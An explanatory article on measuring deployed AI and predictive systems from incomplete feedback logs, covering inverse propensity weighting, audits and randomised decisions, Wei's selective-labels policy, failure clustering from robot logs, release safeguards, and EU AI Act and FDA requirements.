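Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests in a month, and the log contains 240 confirmed successes, 60 confirmed failures and 700 unknowns. The success rate is 80% among the known cases, but the true rate could be from 24% to 94%. The next month, a new version has 180 successes, 20 failures and 800 unknowns. Its success rate among known cases is 90%, which may be because the model is better or because more dissatisfied users left without giving feedback. A log of only the requests with feedback would hide the rise in unknowns.

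The developer can learn much more by checking a random 100 of the first month's 700 unknowns. If 55 turn out to be successes, about 385 of the 700 probably are. Adding the 240 confirmed successes gives about 625 successes out of 1,000, or 62.5%, well below the 80% estimated from the feedback.

### Inverse propensity weighting

In that calculation, every unknown case had the same chance of a check. Inverse propensity weighting extends it to cases with different chances. If $Y_i$ is 1 when case $i$ has the condition of interest and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is its propensity, here the probability that somebody checks it, the estimated number of cases with the condition is

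$$\hat N = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} \frac{Y_i}{p_i}$$

A checked case that had a one-in-eight chance of being checked counts as eight cases like it. The estimate is right on average because each case adds a weight of $1/p_i$ with probability $p_i$, so its average weight is 1.

Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients for a disease and find 60 cases. The hospital then holds a lottery that gives each of the 800 untested patients a one-in-eight chance of a test. If this leads to 100 tests that find 5 cases, each of those cases counts eight times, for an estimate of 40 cases among the 800. Adding the 60 known cases gives 100 among all 1,000 patients, which is the correct total.

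Another lottery might find three cases or seven, so the estimate has a sampling error. If there are $M$ cases among the untested patients and everyone has the same propensity $p$, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{M\,\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{40 \times 7} \approx 17$$

The estimate would therefore typically be off by about 17 cases either way. More tests reduce the error:

| Chance of a test | Tests, on average | Cases found, on average | Weight of each case | Typical error |
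| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 80 | 10 | 0.5 | 80 | 56 cases |
| 1 in 8 | 100 | 5 | 8 | 17 cases |
| 1 in 2 | 400 | 20 | 2 | 6 cases |

Ten tests are almost useless here. An error of 17 is still large, but without a lottery the log would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 800 cases.

The hospital can also use its 100 tests more efficiently. Suppose 200 of the untested patients have a family history of the disease, and 30 of the 40 cases are among them. The hospital could give these patients a one-in-four chance of being tested and the other 600 a one-in-twelve chance. It would find about eight cases on average instead of five, and the typical error would fall to 14. The weights prevent the extra tests in the first group from distorting the total.

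This depends on knowing the propensities, so the log should store each one when the lottery takes place. Working them out afterward can repeat the original mistake. The doctors tested 200 of the 1,000 patients, which suggests a propensity of 20% and a weight of 5. Their 60 cases would then count as 300, three times the true number, because patients who looked ill had a much higher chance of being tested than 20%.

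Weighting cannot correct for patients with a propensity of zero. Suppose 200 of the 800 patients never visit the clinic that runs the lottery, and 20 of the 40 cases are among them. These patients' weight would be one divided by zero, and they have no test results to weight. The weighted estimate would average about 20 cases, half the true number, however many times the hospital repeated the lottery. The hospital has to reach the missing patients or state that its estimate leaves them out. A tiny propensity also causes problems because one case found with a propensity of 1 in 1,000 would add 1,000 to the estimate, more than the total number of patients.

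Trainers can use the same weights when they fit a model, counting each lottery patient eight times, whether ill or healthy. Weighting also helps when there isn't enough space to store every full recording. In *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping a failed run's full trajectory, environment state and model outputs. Suppose a developer does this for 200 failures and keeps a random 1% of 9,800 successes. About two-thirds of the stored runs would be failures, although the real failure rate is 2%. Giving each stored success a weight of 100 restores the correct rate.

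### Ways to find the missing cases

Assigning tests at random is one way to fill the gaps in a log, but the best choice depends on what is missing and who would bear the risk.

| Method | What it adds | What it can't show | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random audits of accepted work | False successes and unnoticed errors | What would have happened after a different decision | Reviewers' time |
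| Randomised decisions | Outcomes for cases that people or a model would normally refuse | Outcomes for cases left out of the lottery | Harm from worse decisions |
| Groups without the model | What happens without its influence | Which piece of advice made the difference | Lost benefits, if the model works |
| Second expert opinions | A judgment on advice that people accepted or rejected | The outcome of the option nobody took | Experts' time |

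Audits of accepted work are usually the easiest to justify, because they don't change what anyone receives. Reviewers have to read private conversations or medical records, though, so a developer may need consent and should limit who sees them. An audit would have caught the shopping attempts that a judge accepted because the customer said thank you. Audits have to include work that looks fine, because reviewers who see only complaints will miss the errors that nobody noticed.

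Randomised decisions provide outcomes that audits cannot. Occasionally showing a programmer a suggestion that the model would have withheld takes a few seconds of their time. Lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom a bank would otherwise refuse costs money, and a default can hurt the borrower as well. In bail decisions, releasing people at random could endanger others, and detaining them at random would be unjust. Comparing strict and lenient judges avoids this by using differences that already exist between their decisions.

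A compromise is to randomise only close calls, where either decision is defensible. This reduces the harm, but the alternative decision still has a propensity of zero in all other cases, including those from any group that the model confidently gets wrong.

A comparison group without the model shows how much the model has changed outcomes. On the ward with sepsis warnings, doctors prevented 30 deteriorations among 1,000 patients. If the hospital had switched off the warnings for a random 100 patients, about three more would have deteriorated. Withholding the warnings may be acceptable while nobody knows whether they help, but is hard to defend once the benefit is clear. A hospital that introduces a model one ward at a time, in random order, can use the wards still waiting for comparison without withholding the model permanently.

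An expert's second opinion is useful when testing the model's advice would be dangerous. The expert should judge the case before seeing the model's answer, since people can pick up a model's bias. Even so, two doctors who learned the same misconception may agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement shouldn't be logged as an outcome.

### How cautious to be as evidence accumulates

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, asks how many risky acceptances are worth making for the sake of learning. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward

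$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i a_i\,(y_i-c)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the decision-maker accepts case $i$ and 0 otherwise, $y_i$ is 1 if the case succeeds, and $c$ is the success rate at which acceptance breaks even. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $c$ is 0.8, a repaid loan earns 0.2, a default loses 0.8 and a refusal earns nothing.

Suppose a lender meets a new type of applicant whose repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. At the average rate of 70%, each loan loses 0.1 on average, so a lender who considered only the next loan would refuse. But making twenty loans would almost always reveal the true rate, at an average cost of 2. Half the time, the lender would find good customers and keep lending to them, earning 0.1 per loan. Otherwise, the lender would stop. Ignoring the discount, the expected earnings would cover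 the cost of the experiment after about 40 more applicants.

Wei shows that when applicants all look alike, the best policy is to accept another whenever the success rate so far is above a threshold that rises with the number of acceptances. Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of loans are repaid. If 7 of 10 applicants have repaid, the true rate could easily be above 80%, and another loan may be worth making to learn more about the rate. If 700 of 1,000 have repaid, the true rate is almost certainly below 80%, so another loan would only lose money.

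Wei extends the rule to applicants with different features. If there are only a few types, each type gets its own threshold. Otherwise, a model estimates each applicant's chance of success, and the lender accepts more readily when that estimate is uncertain. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* tests these policies on simulated and real data, including lending and criminal justice records, and they consistently earn more than the alternatives.

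The rule has a drawback for a system that will stay in use for years. In the simplest case, a refusal adds no evidence, so once the success rate for a type of applicant falls below the threshold, the lender refuses every later applicant of that type. This maximises the expected reward if the true rate never changes. But a group that had bad luck early on, or has since become better at repaying, gets no chance to improve its record. A lender who expects change should keep accepting a small random share, even though this lowers the expected reward under Wei's formula.

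### Sorting failures by cause

A good log may contain thousands of failures, far more than engineers can watch. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, use general-purpose AI models to sort them:

1. A program takes the video around each failure and keeps only frames that differ clearly from one another.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro describes what happened and suggests a cause.
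3. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorts the suggested causes into groups. It does this several times with differently worded instructions and merges the results.
4. The second model assigns each failure to the groups that fit and flags any that fit none.

They tested this on RoboFail, a collection of kitchen robot failures that experts had already sorted into eight categories. The suggested causes matched the experts' in 76% of the simulated failures but only 57% of the real ones, as scored by a language model. The final groups covered all eight categories.

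In a simulated office, a robot's collisions fell into groups by hazard, such as thin objects that stick out, blank walls and gaps too narrow for the robot. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 more training samples in places with these hazards, and the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34%. Grouping failures also improved a model that detects signs of a crash in dashcam videos, raising its F1 score, which combines missed crashes and false alarms, from 54% to 71%.

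Gupta and colleagues warn that the models can produce plausible but wrong explanations, and the lower agreement on real robots suggests this happens often. The method starts from runs already marked as failures, so it can't find failures that were recorded as successes. The log should also show which system was in control, because a safety layer can cause failures that look like the robot's.

The number of collisions in a situation shows how dangerous it is only when compared with the total number of attempts. Suppose a robot had 40 collisions with glass doors and 10 in narrow gaps. If it encountered 4,000 glass doors and 50 narrow gaps, its collision rates were 1% and 20%, so narrow gaps were riskier per attempt despite having fewer collisions.

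### Safeguards when the model changes

Gao and colleagues treat releasing new weights as a separate step that requires validation. Cursor, for example, tests each new version of Composer before release. The tests need to use results that the model, its users and the judge that supplies its rewards can't influence.

A test can lose its value if developers use it too often. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, each with a 70% chance of passing any of 100 test tasks. The best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, by luck. Developers who choose the version with the highest score and then report that score will overstate the model's ability. They can avoid this by scoring the chosen version on tasks they didn't use to choose it. A fixed set of tasks is still useful for comparing versions over time, but developers also need new cases as users and conditions change.

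For robots, developers should report unaided and rescued successes separately:

| Version | Unaided successes | Rescued successes | Failures | Combined success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 60 | 35 | 5 | 95% |
| New | 50 | 48 | 2 | 98% |

In this table, the combined rate improves even though the robot finishes fewer tasks alone. The new version may be worse, or more cautious operators may have stepped in when the robot didn't need help. Reviewing some of the extra takeovers would show which explanation is right.

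Slow outcomes can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose 10% of patients return to hospital within 90 days, at a steady rate. A hospital introduces a new model and looks at the log 90 days later. The patients treated under the new model have had 45 days of follow-up on average, so only about 5% of them have returned. The new model seems to have halved the old model's 10% readmission rate, even though it has changed nothing. The hospital should log each patient's outcome as unknown until the 90 days are over, and compare the two models only on patients with complete follow-up.

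If a release goes wrong, the developer needs to be able to return to the earlier model. This rollback requires a copy of that model and its settings, and preferably a rule, written before the release, for when to go back to it. It also requires provenance, a record of which model version produced each log entry. If a bad version ran for a week, its false successes remain in the log after the rollback, and the next model could learn the same fault from them. Version numbers let trainers find those entries and remove or relabel them. A rollback doesn't reverse the effects on people, such as a refused loan or a missed treatment, so a gradual release that starts with a few users is safer than relying on a quick withdrawal.

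### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its main rules on logs and feedback loops cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and medical devices. A coding assistant such as Composer would normally fall outside these rules.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must prevent, or at least minimise, feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later receives, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system biased against a group of applicants. The bias can grow if the developer retrains the system on its own output.

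The wording fits the patrol software well but the sepsis warnings less well, because a correct warning can also spoil the next training set. It is also unclear how far the duty applies to a model that stays fixed until its developer releases a retrained version. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15.

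Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system. The Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to aai-institute's *Record keeping*, except for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the minimum for these systems, which includes the times of use, the reference database, the people who verified the results and the input data that led to a match. The minimum doesn't include input data from searches that found no match, so a log that met only this standard could reveal false matches but not the people the system missed.

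According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must monitor a system after sale by actively collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. The monitoring could include the audits and delayed outcomes described above, although the article doesn't prescribe particular methods.

The dates changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act. This is the position in December 2026, with the US rules for comparison:

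| Rule | Does it apply now? |
| --- | --- |
| Articles 12 and 15, for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 12 and 15, for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | No, from 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72 | Formally since 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
| US change-control plans for medical AI | Yes, but makers choose whether to use one |

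The amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, but not the part of the Act that contains Article 72. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A model that retrains every few weeks could therefore come under the rules if retraining counts as a significant change. AI-enabled machinery, which includes many industrial robots, will instead follow machinery rules that are due to include similar requirements by August 2028. The technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists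 only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI plan updates in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission for each one, provided that the device remains safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). RAPS (2024) reported that an earlier version of the guidance added a section on version control.

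The guidance is nonbinding, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study that found most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use these plans. Makers without a plan can still update a model, but they may need a new submission, which gives them a reason to leave the model unchanged while patients and medical practice change.
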